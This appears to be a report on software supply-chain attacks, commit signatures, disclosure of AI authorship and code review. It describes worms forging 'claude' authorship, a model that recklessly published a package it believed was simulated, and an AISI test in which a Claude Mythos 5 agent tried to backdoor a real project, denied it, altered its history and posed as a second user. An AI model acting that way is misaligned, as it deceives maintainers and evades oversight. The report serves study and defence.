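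PyPI had assumed that a program wouldn't make the effort to open an account. The model kept trying email providers until it found one whose address PyPI would accept. PyPI also requires a second factor on every account, which presumably didn't stop the model. A second factor can show that the same account holder has come back, but not that the holder is a person. An approval queue might not have helped, because the model owned the account and could perhaps have approved its own release.

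PyPI's systems caught the package by checking the package itself, and removed it without anyone having to establish who or what had published it. This supports the view that releases should face checks whoever is behind them. But the check came too late for the 15 systems. A waiting period before installation could have protected users during that hour. pnpm, an alternative tool for installing npm packages, already delays very new releases by default, as InfoQ notes, and a Python installer that did the same would have ignored this package.

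Anthropic first considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further analysis, Anthropic judged that the model had been misaligned, because the model had reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. Its reasoning had repeatedly described the internet it could reach as simulated. When the researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to other instances of the same model, those instances classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

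In an Anthropic experiment, researchers replayed parts of a model's run and added a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Telling an agent at the start of a long session not to publish is therefore a weak safeguard compared with withholding publishing credentials.

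The test was unusual because the task was to carry out an attack and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

### Should registries ask whether an AI wrote the code?

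None of the registry rules above requires a publisher to declare whether an AI wrote a package. npm's staging process doesn't include this question, and provenance attestations don't identify an author.

There is a case for registries asking maintainers whether they used AI, because people who install a package rarely read the pull requests where projects record this, and the registry page is the only record many of them will see. But a registry can't check the answer. Careful maintainers might say yes because an AI completed a single line, while someone with something to hide would say no. The label would be most common on packages from honest people, which users might then avoid for the wrong reason.

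Registries could give users better information about facts the registry observes directly, such as whether a version went through staging and what kind of second factor the approver used. npm doesn't state this clearly for each version. One developer has asked it to, because tools that install packages have to guess this from other data.

If registries do ask about AI, a narrower and more useful question would be whether an agent published the version without any person approving it. OpenSSF's draft policy also requires disclosure when no person was involved. Users normally assume somebody decided to publish a release, and they would want to know when nobody did. For versions that go through staging, npm already has part of the answer in its records, although an agent with a maintainer's second factor would look the same there as the maintainer.

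## What a valid signature proves

Ines's agent, or a thief, can use her credentials to get a Verified badge or release a package. In August 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer whose packages are part of a great many JavaScript projects.

### The worm that began with keyv

Jared Wray maintains keyv, a library that stores values under keys, and related packages such as flat-cache. These packages come with ESLint, a popular program for checking JavaScript code, so many developers run them without having chosen them. On 4 August an attacker used Wray's GitHub account to add malicious code to keyv and release it as version 6.0.0. The code stole access tokens and passwords from machines that installed the package, then used them to publish itself inside other people's packages. Researchers named this worm ChainDrop.

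*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes two waves. The first was 11 packages from Wray's own projects, released through those projects' normal workflows. The second began three minutes after keyv 6.0.0 appeared, and in under four hours the worm used stolen credentials to republish 433 packages belonging to unrelated organisations.

Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) both report over 400 packages, close to Likhith's 444. Aguirre's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (2026) gives 434 packages and 1,381 versions, against Likhith's 2,212 versions. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido counted 868 packages, also with 1,381 versions. Since 868 is twice 434, one of the two may have counted wrongly. Another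 security firm, SafeDep, had itself verified only 353 versions of 79 packages. A little over 400 packages seems the safest figure. The number of versions is harder to settle, because the worm republished the whole version history of some packages and npm was deleting versions as researchers counted.

Download figures suggest a larger attack than anyone has shown. Developers downloaded keyv almost 620 million times in the 30 days before the attack, according to Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026), which warns that this figure measures reach, not infections. Likhith gives some evidence about actual infections. StepSecurity, the company that published the analysis, searched about 44,000 public workflow runs from projects it monitors for contact with the worm's server and found 15. Five were its own tests, and the other ten belonged to Backstage, a widely used developer portal. Likhith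 found no evidence that Backstage had lost any credentials.

Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026), Wiz and Likhith all attribute the attack to a takeover of Wray's GitHub account. Aguirre writes instead that somebody got into the npm account, but Likhith has the better evidence, because npm's records show that the projects' trusted publisher, not a stored token, uploaded all 11 packages in the first wave. When Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) appeared, it was still unknown how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and Wray, npm and GitHub had made no public statement.

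### What the records showed that morning

At 09:02 UTC a commit in Wray's name added the malicious code. It was unsigned, so by default GitHub showed no label on it.

Five commits that did have GitHub's signature followed two minutes later, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026). Their author was github-actions[bot], the identity GitHub's build service uses. They added settings files that could restart the worm whenever a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or began a Claude Code session there, provided the developer had marked the folder as trusted.

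Likhith and Elastic Security Labs report that as the worm spread to other repositories, it committed the same kind of files under the name "claude". Aguirre adds that the worm used a GitHub interface whose commits GitHub signs, so its changes appeared with a Verified badge and an AI assistant's name. Aguirre inferred this from text decoded from the program. Datadog Security Labs and Snyk documented signed commits in keyv's own repository, but those were in the build service's name. In both accounts, GitHub's badge appeared on changes that no maintainer wanted. Aguirre thinks the attacker chose the name "claude" because developers have learned to skim past agents' commits.

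At 09:35 keyv's release workflow published version 6.0.0 with a valid provenance attestation. The attacker did not need to forge the attestation, because the malicious code was already in the repository when the workflow built the package and Sigstore certified it. A user who accepted only packages with provenance would still have accepted this one. The library worked normally because its compiled code was identical to the last release candidate's.

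| Record | What it correctly showed | What a user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verified badge on the commits adding settings files | GitHub signed commits made as its build service | The project wanted the change |
| Attestation for keyv 6.0.0 | The project's workflow built the package from one particular commit | Wray had approved that commit |
| Trusted publisher named as uploader | The registered workflow asked npm to publish | A maintainer had decided to release |
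| "claude" as a commit's author | Somebody had entered that name | Claude wrote the change |

Aguirre writes that every one of these signatures "attests that the machinery ran correctly." None shows that a person intended the change or looked at it.

At 09:08, a comment from Wray's account warned of unexpected code in the repository: "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated." The release went out 27 minutes later. Datadog Security Labs doesn't identify who wrote the comment. If it was Wray, he and the attacker were using the same account at the same time, and GitHub logged both the warning and the attack under his name.

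Requiring signed commits on the main branch might have slowed the attacker. The rule should have stopped the unsigned commits in Wray's name, but the attacker could also get GitHub to sign commits, as happened with the five commits from the build service, and an account that owns a repository can usually change its rules.

### Would an approval queue have stopped the release?

None of these reports mentions staged publishing on Wray's packages. It was apparently not in force, since the workflows published straight to npm, which a stage-only limit would have prevented. GitHub's feature was opt-in and less than three months old.

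With that limit on, version 6.0.0 would have waited in the queue for a maintainer to approve it with a second factor. The attacker is known to have controlled a GitHub account, but the reports don't show that they controlled Wray's npm login or second factor. Without those, the release should have gone no further. A maintainer who had seen the warning, which came 27 minutes before the release, could also have rejected the version.

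The queue would have offered less protection if nobody had noticed anything. A release candidate for 6.0.0 was already out, so a maintainer might well have been expecting the final version. The name and version number would have looked right, and the maintainer could have approved the release without opening it.

If Wray alone had staged releases, that would not have protected the 433 packages in the second wave, because they belonged to other people. Elastic Security Labs found that the worm could spread this way only with npm tokens that had permission to publish without a second factor. GitHub plans to bar these tokens from direct publishing. If it had already done so, the worm could only have queued versions for the packages' owners to approve.

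### IronWorm and a flaw in npm's matching

Before ChainDrop, a worm called IronWorm also used Claude's name. The security company JFrog published an analysis of it on 4 June 2026, after it had compromised 37 npm packages. getcommit.dev's *IronWorm Commits as “claude.” It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. All of the worm's commits in victims' repositories named Claude as the author and had dull messages about tests and formatting. Their dates were false, some by 13 years, which git allows because it checks neither dates nor author names.

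IronWorm also spread through trusted publishing. It altered victims' release workflows to publish its own code, and the resulting packages had valid attestations. The maintainers had assumed that only they would change the workflow file. IronWorm did little damage because researchers caught it before it reached any popular package.

The site that summarised JFrog's report sells a tool that scores packages by their history, and it points out that IronWorm's packages had single publishers and few downloads. Such a score would have helped much less with keyv, which had a long and genuine record. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked the campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

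In all these cases the registry identified the right workflow, but a flaw that Bloom Security disclosed in October meant that npm could identify the wrong one. Adebayo (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm had tied a package's trusted publisher to the repository's name rather than its permanent ID. Names can change hands, so PyPI also checks the owner's ID. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them. An attacker would not have needed to steal any credentials. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

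A valid record identifies the machinery correctly only if the names in it still refer to what they referred to when the maintainer registered them.

### Woodruff's argument about trusted publishing

In July, the security engineer William Woodruff explained in ENOSUCHBLOG's *You shouldn’t trust Trusted Publishing* why nobody should read trusted publishing as a sign of safety. The trust in the name is between machines, with PyPI trusting GitHub's statement about which workflow is asking to upload. Woodruff calls it a "category error" to argue for or against the scheme based on whether humans can trust it.

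On this argument, the keyv case is not evidence against trusted publishing, because npm checked whether the request came from the registered workflow, and it did. The second wave also supports trusted publishing, since the worm relied on stored tokens, which projects using trusted publishing can delete. However, IronWorm shows that malicious code running inside the registered workflow can pass the same check.

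Woodruff is right about the mechanism, but the users' misreading is understandable. They see a badge on a package's page, next to words such as "trusted" and "verified", and few will read PyPI's caveats. After the keyv attack, Wiz's advice to security teams still included provenance controls "where available". These controls are worth having, but they would have accepted every release in the first wave.

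The misreading matters even when no crime is involved. If Ines's agent merges and tags a release she has never read, the release's attestation will be as valid as keyv's.

### What each view has to add

Snyk describes Wray as a victim, although the release commits had his name on them and came through his account. This suggests that a name isn't enough to make somebody answerable without evidence that the named person performed the act. Ines makes that evidence harder to get by deliberately giving her agent her login. If a harmful release goes out in her name, she may have intended it, her agent may have misunderstood an instruction, or a thief may have used her account. The records could be identical in all three cases, so an honest maintainer would struggle to prove what happened, and a dishonest one could choose the most convenient explanation. The kernel's rule that only a person may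 add the sign-off provides real evidence only if the agent cannot add it.

Even if reputation covers only a maintainer's own work, an attacker who controls the account gets that reputation too. Limiting trust to handwritten code would not have warned keyv's users, who saw an expected release from a familiar maintainer. Banning agents' commits has a small benefit, because a project can then treat any commit from "claude" as a sign of an intrusion, while a project that welcomes them has to work out which ones are real. But a ban would not have exposed the commits that put the malware into keyv's release, which were in Wray's name.

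The worm strengthens the case for agents having their own keys. Imitating Claude only took typing a name, and a project that expected a signature from its own agent's key could have rejected the imitation. A badge that only shows GitHub's signature isn't enough, because GitHub signs for many users and programs. The signature has to be tied to one agent and the person directing it, as Copilot's signed commits are. The key also has to be out of the worm's reach. According to Wiz, the worm tried to steal credentials that its predecessors didn't, including the stored logins of Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A future version would probably also target an agent's key stored in a file on Ines's laptop.

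Supporters of checks before release can point to defences that worked without checking who had signed anything. Chainguard reports that malware scans and a waiting period kept every affected version from its customers, though this is a claim about its own product. Version 12 of the npm program, which blocks unapproved install scripts by default, would also have prevented the infection at installation.

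The project's own checks did worse, because the attacker could edit them. The first malicious commit included a test that treated the new code as an intended feature, and a later commit removed the test before the release. The attacker also rewrote the script that decides which version users get by default. Wray had kept that setting outside the repository, but the new script let a file inside the repository override it. A check on Ines's releases is therefore only as strong as the rule about who may change it, and an agent session that can edit both the parser and its tests is in the same position as the attacker.

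### What signatures still give

Signatures and attestations were useful as soon as the attack became known. The attestation for keyv 6.0.0 recorded the exact commit and workflow run, so researchers could go straight to the malicious change. Datadog Security Labs traced nine of the other bad releases to a single commit and a single run. Researchers could also show that several related packages, which had reached version 6.0.0 a few minutes before the attack's first release, were clean. This spared users of those packages a needless clean-up.

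Sigstore's log also preserved evidence after the repository was gone. Somebody deleted a malicious commit from GitHub, early public reports of the attack disappeared, and by the evening Wray's account and repositories were unavailable. Because the log is separate from GitHub, its entry for keyv 6.0.0 remained and helped Datadog Security Labs establish the order of events.

A missing attestation can also be informative. When attackers compromised the popular package axios in March 2026, they published by hand with a stolen npm token, and Likhith calls the absence of provenance the clearest warning sign in that case. Researchers disagree about whether it was also a sign in ChainDrop's second wave. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm's usual method of republishing packages produced no attestation, and that its code for making one targeted a single project. Likhith says the worm attached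 attestations it had generated itself. If Datadog is right, a tool that compared each release with the one before would have flagged any victim's package that normally had provenance.

Revocation is the benefit that the worm undermined most. Ines can cancel her own key, but when GitHub signs a commit on her account's behalf, she has no key to cancel and has to cut off the access instead. ChainDrop could leave behind a program that ran a command chosen by the attacker when a stolen GitHub token stopped working. Wiz found that the attacker could switch this on for selected machines. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) therefore advised victims to isolate and clean a machine before revoking anything. Until they finish, the stolen token still works, and what the thief does with it elsewhere can still receive a valid signature.

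## How accurate and useful records of AI involvement are

Even when Ines's key and account are safe, a valid signature doesn't show whether she or her agent wrote a change, so users and reviewers have to check the credit line. That line can be missing from a commit that an agent made, or appear on one that no agent touched. Both errors happened in 2026, apparently without anyone meaning to deceive.

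### A project in which agents made every commit

To measure how often credit is missing, researchers need to know who wrote each commit. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) knew this for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* because they had run the agents themselves. They had AI agents translate a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People set the goals, decided what to do when the Lean code and the published proof did not match, and audited the final theorem. Language models wrote all 126,367 lines and made every commit.

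The researchers then checked what the project's git history showed. On 24 June 2026 it held 2,778 commits. They grouped the different names that belonged to the same author, and searched the author fields and Co-authored-by trailers for agents:

| How the commit appears in the history | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
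| Under a person's account, with no mention of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

An outsider could recognise only the first two groups as agents' work, and together they account for 788 commits, or 28.4%. The 2,314 commits under people's accounts make up 83.3%, so someone relying on the author field would conclude that people wrote five sixths of the library, although they wrote none of it. Searching the trailers as well would correct only 324 of those 2,314 mistakes, about one in seven.

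Most of the credit to agents went missing because of git's defaults. At first the agents ran in terminals on the researchers' machines, used the names in the git settings there, and added no trailers. The researchers later gave the agents separate identities and trailers. The project's discussions have a similar gap, since agents used the researchers' GitHub accounts to post 782 replies to reviewers' comments.

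The 28.4% figure comes from a single, extreme project, so it isn't an estimate for open source in general. But Lu and colleagues had no reason to hide the agents, whose abilities were the subject of their paper. Developers who are embarrassed about using AI probably leave worse records.

Logs kept outside git were more informative. The researchers could use them to attribute about 80% of the recorded tokens, the units of text that models process, to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But these logs were also incomplete, because the project's automated GitHub workflows kept no token counts for April and May.

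### Credit to Copilot for code it did not write

The opposite error came from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In March 2026 it gained a setting that adds a Co-authored-by line for Copilot to commits containing AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!*, the setting was off by default until Microsoft product manager Courtney Webster submitted a pull request in April that changed the default.

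Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the switch to 16 April, after which the editor credited Copilot whenever AI was involved, even if it had generated no code. The editor also added the credit to commits by people who had turned off its AI features, and to commits Copilot hadn't helped with.

Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the pull request, apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough testing. Vasyura wrote that there had been no ill intent and that some customers expected the feature, which many similar tools had. Microsoft turned the feature off by default again. Vasyura attributed the reversal to the bug, not the angry reaction, and confirmed that testing had caught the bug before the release.

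In a Hacker News discussion that Windows Central used as a source, one developer explained why a false credit was more than an annoyance. The change was not immediately visible, so an employer might find the line and conclude that the developer had used an unapproved AI tool.

A Copilot credit in a commit from those weeks may mean that Copilot wrote the code, did something minor, or did nothing. These credit lines remain in each project's history unless somebody rewrites the commits, and few projects will do that to remove one line.

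### Recognising an agent's work without the credit line

If credit lines are unreliable, maintainers might try to recognise an agent's work from the commit itself. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories. They identified the work of five agents from account names or, for Claude Code, from its credit line. They then removed the lines that identified the agents, trained several programs to distinguish agents' commits from people's, and tested the programs on repositories not used in training.

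The best detector had a ROC AUC of 0.859, meaning it would rate a random agent commit as more suspicious than a random human commit about 86% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a smaller sample, gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did about as well as the two main trained detectors without any training for the task.

The detector is less useful for labeling real commits, because agents made only 5.9% of those in the test. In every 1,000 commits, it caught about 29 of the 59 made by agents and wrongly flagged about 59 made by people, so two out of three flags were wrong. Reviewing only the most suspicious 1% of commits didn't help much. With one of the other detectors, 32% of those flags were right, and they covered only 5% of the agents' commits.

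Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, because Horikawa and colleagues classed a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI. An agent's commit without a credit line would therefore be in the human group. They don't know how much this affected the results, or in which direction.

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector's score for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. A developer who asks Claude Code for short messages would therefore hide much of what the detector uses. People's own messages have also become longer since 2021, which narrows the difference.

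The detectors also performed worse over time and on unfamiliar agents. The best one scored only 0.524 on Claude Code when trained without any of that agent's work. Another, trained in June 2025 and never updated, scored 0.83 on Copilot that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that a change in Copilot's workflow caused the dip, since fewer of its messages contained its usual "Initial plan" line at that time.

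*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported better results for whole pull requests. The study used 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 that its dataset listed as human. AgenTag separated the two groups with an F1 score of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1.

A pull request contains more text than a commit, which may explain part of the difference. But Ghaleb also tested on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people, where false alarms lower the score less. One detector in the commit study scored 0.78 on a similar measure with a balanced sample, but its developers calculated that only 17% of its flags would be right at the real share of agent commits.

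AgenTag could also identify which agent was involved, though less reliably when the agent didn't name itself. Its F1 for Claude Code was 0.717 with the self-identifying text and 0.446 without it, while its F1 for OpenAI's Codex fell by only 0.009. The dataset's compilers had found Claude Code's 458 pull requests by its credit line, so the higher score partly measures whether AgenTag can detect a line that was in every example.

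Both studies removed the credit lines from agents' work that was originally disclosed. Nobody knows whether work by developers who hide their agents looks the same, since those developers may also shorten the commit message and edit the code.

Ghaleb found evidence that the label "human" is often wrong. The dataset assigned it according to whose account submitted the pull request, but 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human (5.0%) openly mentioned an AI tool's involvement. Among the 87 that AgenTag rated most likely to be an agent's work, 39% did so, although the program had not seen those mentions. AgenTag was evidently detecting real signs of AI involvement, and 5% is a minimum because it counts only open mentions.

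Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a pull request to an open-source media player was AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent credited. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. The researchers don't take a side because the available evidence doesn't settle what happened.

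### Do developers choose what to disclose?

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, treats disclosure as a social strategy. In this view, developers want to be open about AI but fear that their peers will think less of their work, so they choose their words carefully. Of the 14,300 commits Kraishan analysed, made in 7,393 repositories between 2023 and 2025, only 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool. The rate was 80.5% for Claude but 9.0% for Copilot.

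Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated". So the 29.5% applies only to developers who had already mentioned AI, or seemed to, since one search term ("cursor") is also an ordinary programming word. The study can't show how many developers used AI without mentioning it.

Default settings are a simpler explanation than strategy for the gap between Claude and Copilot. Claude Code adds a credit line unless the user switches it off, while VS Code had no setting to add one for Copilot until after the study. Kraishan reports that explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025, and takes this as a sign that communities were adapting. The spread of tools that add the line automatically would produce the same rise. Developers can change a default, but many probably never think about it.

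In the study, commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, and the tone of the responses stayed neutral. The choice of tool predicted the reception 20 to 30 times better than the wording of the credit did. Disclosing AI use seems to have brought these developers a little extra scrutiny, which is arguably the purpose of disclosure, but the study did not compare them with developers who did not disclose it.

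### What should the line say?

In July 2026 Benson Muite was writing guidelines for Mankala, a project hoping to join KDE. He asked KDE's developers whether a commit made with a coding agent should list the agent as a co-author or just acknowledge it (Muite, 2026, *Commit signing and message policy*). KDE's commit policy predated coding agents, and KDE projects had made different choices.

The kernel's developers had argued over the same question in 2025, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. David Alan Gilbert proposed a Generated-by line for patches produced by language models or by older tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites C code according to patterns. Sasha Levin suggested the kernel's existing Co-developed-by line, but that normally needs a sign-off from the co-developer, which an AI cannot give. The kernel ended up with a third wording, Assisted-by.

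The Co-authored-by trailer credits the agent in the same way as a human colleague, and Generated-by implies that the tool produced the code. Assisted-by leaves the person as the author but can describe anything from a corrected comment to a whole driver.

Even the most vaguely worded rule leaves some cases unclear. In March 2026, kernel developer Theodore Ts'o described one in an exchange with Levin (2026, *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*). Ts'o had made a patch to address concerns that an AI review bot raised about some kernel code. The patch contained no AI-generated code, but its description quoted the bot. Under the kernel's rule, patches were supposed to carry the AI disclosure tag whenever AI tools "contribute to kernel development". That arguably included this patch, but a reviewer who saw the tag would expect generated code.

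### The kernel replaces the model's name with "LLM"

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner first proposed replacing the agent's name and model version in the kernel's Assisted-by line with "LLM". In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026), he objected that these details gave AI companies free advertising and complained that nobody could say what they were for. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, he wrote, most people other than core contributors ignored the rule.

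Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, replied the same day with the original reasons as he remembered them. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or the model turned out to favour some type of security flaw, developers could find the commits it might have affected. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would ever be needed. Mark Brown (2026), another kernel developer, recalled that the names were also supposed to help people assess patches, but he wasn't sure whether the differences they saw came from the tool or the user's skill.

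Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the kernel should either enforce the rule or drop it. LWN had found only 31 such commits in all of Linux 7.0, and 105 among more than 12,000 waiting for version 7.1. The number rose more than twentyfold in two releases, but it is unclear from these counts how much of the rise came from greater use of AI and how much from better compliance.

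On 2 July Jeff Layton went further than Brauner by proposing a patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He argued that the data was flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for collecting it. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and that the requirement should at least remain visible.

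Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag because he used it to identify patches written with an LLM, which he argued needed a different kind of review. He didn't mind what the tag contained as long as it stayed. If he thought somebody had left it out, he could ask them to add it, and "if they lie, well, that's on them." Kroah-Hartman (2026) also noted that some people liked to show off their model while some companies refused to let the model's name appear. Pinchart used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it.

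Ts'o saw a practical problem with requiring the model's name, because developers might be using unreleased products with secret names. He added that the program around the model was becoming just as relevant, since the same tool can run different models.

Mauro Carvalho Chehab saw no more point in crediting an LLM than in crediting a compiler or a search engine. He cared whether the patch was good, and said bad AI patches were usually easy to spot from their flowery descriptions, useless comments and needless rewrites. If people wanted a label, Chehab (2026) suggested teaching Sashiko, an automated patch reviewer, to add a warning, which he thought would be more reliable than asking people to tag their own work. Research on detection suggests otherwise, at least for competent patches. The signs Chehab described identify careless patches, which a reviewer would reject anyway.

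By Pinchart's count, most people in the discussion wanted to know how the contributor had used the LLM. One developer suggested sample notes to follow the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". David Hildenbrand drafted a rule requiring a short description whenever AI had generated a significant part of the code, comments or patch description, and Stoakes (2026), a fellow developer, encouraged him to submit it. Konstantin Ryabitsev already had his agent add such notes, for example "[design, codegen, tests]". Brauner preferred to let each part of the kernel have its own rules.

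When Corbet circulated Brauner's patch again on 22 July, he wrote that he was nervous about applying it without a consensus because he didn't think it was his role to set this sort of policy. By September the tag specified in the Linux kernel documentation was just "Assisted-by: LLM", with optional names of specialised analysis tools such as Coccinelle. The new rule kept the signal Kroah-Hartman wanted and removed the advertising, but it also removed the detail needed for Corbet's two tracing purposes and didn't require the description that most people in the discussion had asked for.

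### Bitcoin Core discourages agents as co-authors

Two days after Corbet circulated the patch, a developer of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, proposed a one-line addition to the project's rules. In *Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* (sedited, 2026), the developer argued that contributors must understand the changes they submit, that listing an agent as co-author undermines this, and that only somebody capable of fully understanding a commit should be its co-author. Other contributors approved, and the project merged the change within a day.

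One of them, l0rinc, repeated the comparison with compilers and Stack Overflow, and added that anyone who still feels the need to credit the AI hasn't absorbed its output well enough to take full responsibility for it. l0rinc also cited guidance from the US Copyright Office that applicants should not list an AI as an author simply because they used it. That guidance is about registering copyright, so it doesn't cover whether a project should record AI use for other purposes.

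l0rinc ended the comment by noting that two AI models had proofread it and were not co-authors, and that any grammar mistakes were l0rinc's own. This is a good example of disclosure without shared responsibility, which is also the idea behind the kernel's Assisted-by line. But nobody in the Bitcoin Core discussion proposed a similar line for commits. Another contributor wanted to discourage AI-generated commit messages too, because they can be hard to understand. If contributors followed both pieces of advice, reviewers would lose the credit line and also the long messages that detectors rely on.

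The Linux kernel and Bitcoin Core both hold a person responsible for a change, but they differ on whether reviewers also need to know that a model was involved.

### What each use needs from the record

Developers want this information for several purposes, and a record that is good enough for one can be useless for another:

| Use | When people need the record | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
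| Directing reviewers' attention | Before the merge | That a model wrote part of the change, and preferably which part |
| Licensing | Possibly years later | The model, and the commits or lines it produced |
| Tracing an incident | After something fails | The tool and session, and proof that nobody forged them |
| Research | After many commits | A consistent definition and a known rate of error |

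Reviewers need the least from these records. Pinchart told the kernel list that he didn't need a tag at all, as long as the submitter gave him the information in some readable form. A false "LLM" label makes a reviewer take some extra care, while a missing one may let a bug into the project. The patch *add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* warned kernel contributors that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work", but honest contributors may also wait longer if reviewers use the tag to set priorities. Because so many people omit it, reviewers can't safely take less care when it is absent.

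A copyright ruling would require much more of these records. Suppose a court found that a certain model reproduced protected code, and the Linux developers wanted to find everything it had written for them. A tag that reads "LLM" would only narrow the search to AI-assisted commits. Older tags with model names would narrow it further, but only for contributors who had followed the rule. Even with a complete list, somebody would still have to find out which of those commits contained copied code.

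To trace a fault, developers need to know what else came from the same source. When the genealogist finds that Ines's library accepts 29 February 1900, for example, a list of changes made in the same session or with the same tool would help. A plain trailer rarely identifies the session, and the IronWorm attackers showed that anyone can label a commit "claude". Attackers have a strong motive to use a false label, which reviewers don't have to worry about when the tag comes from an honest colleague.

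Lu and colleagues traced three defective statements in their library back to the commits or pull requests that introduced them, and worked out how long each had gone unnoticed. One introduced on 27 March went unnoticed for 29 days, until an automated reviewer removed its "complete" marker on 25 April. Tracing the faults didn't depend on naming the right author, because the repository kept dated pull requests, review comments and issues. This kind of history may help more than a credit line when developers are investigating a single fault, but it helps less when they suspect everything a particular model wrote.

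Researchers can tolerate errors in how individual commits are labeled if they know the size and direction of those errors. Horikawa and colleagues advise treating counts of credited agent commits as a minimum, and the label "human" as meaning only that nobody found evidence of an agent. Changes to a tool's default settings are harder to correct for. VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a graph of Copilot credits over those months would partly reflect Microsoft's decisions rather than developers' use of AI.

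Some easy counts have not been made either. In September 2026, Torvalds joked that AI had made a test version of Linux 7.3 unusually large. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* pointed out that anyone could count the Assisted-by lines in that version, though the total would understate AI use because people add the lines voluntarily and the rules exempt trivial uses.

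Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their involvement when they make a commit, in signed data that survives later edits and merges. They also recommend that projects that need this information require disclosure and check for it automatically. An automatic check can confirm that every contributor has made a disclosure but not that it is true, so it would mainly catch people who forgot.

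Forgetting is a large part of the problem, though, and it is easy to fix. If Ines gives her agent sessions their own git name from the first day, every commit they make will carry that name, and nobody will have to remember to add a trailer. Lu and colleagues did this only after making many of their 1,990 unmarked commits.

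## Whether review catches bad changes

Most projects with an AI policy expect a person to have read each commit, whether or not it credits an agent. Of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes found, 88 require a human in the loop, while 60 require contributors to disclose their use of AI. The sign-off, the named principal and the approval queue are all more useful if that person looks closely. This section examines how often people read agents' code and whether they notice problems in it.

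### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, two people noticed and stopped an AI agent that was trying to put malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that its researchers ran 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. The researchers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do. The public doesn't get the models without those filters.

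On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The researchers stopped the tests and found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

That agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code merged, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It had wrongly concluded that the project was connected to its exercise. Its pull request combined the harmful code with a working bug fix. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It then posed as a user of the software from a second account and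 said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The project's maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

Review worked here because a person read the code itself and the maintainer didn't simply accept the second account's assurances. The project's automated checks might not have helped, since the agent had tried to hide the code from them. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

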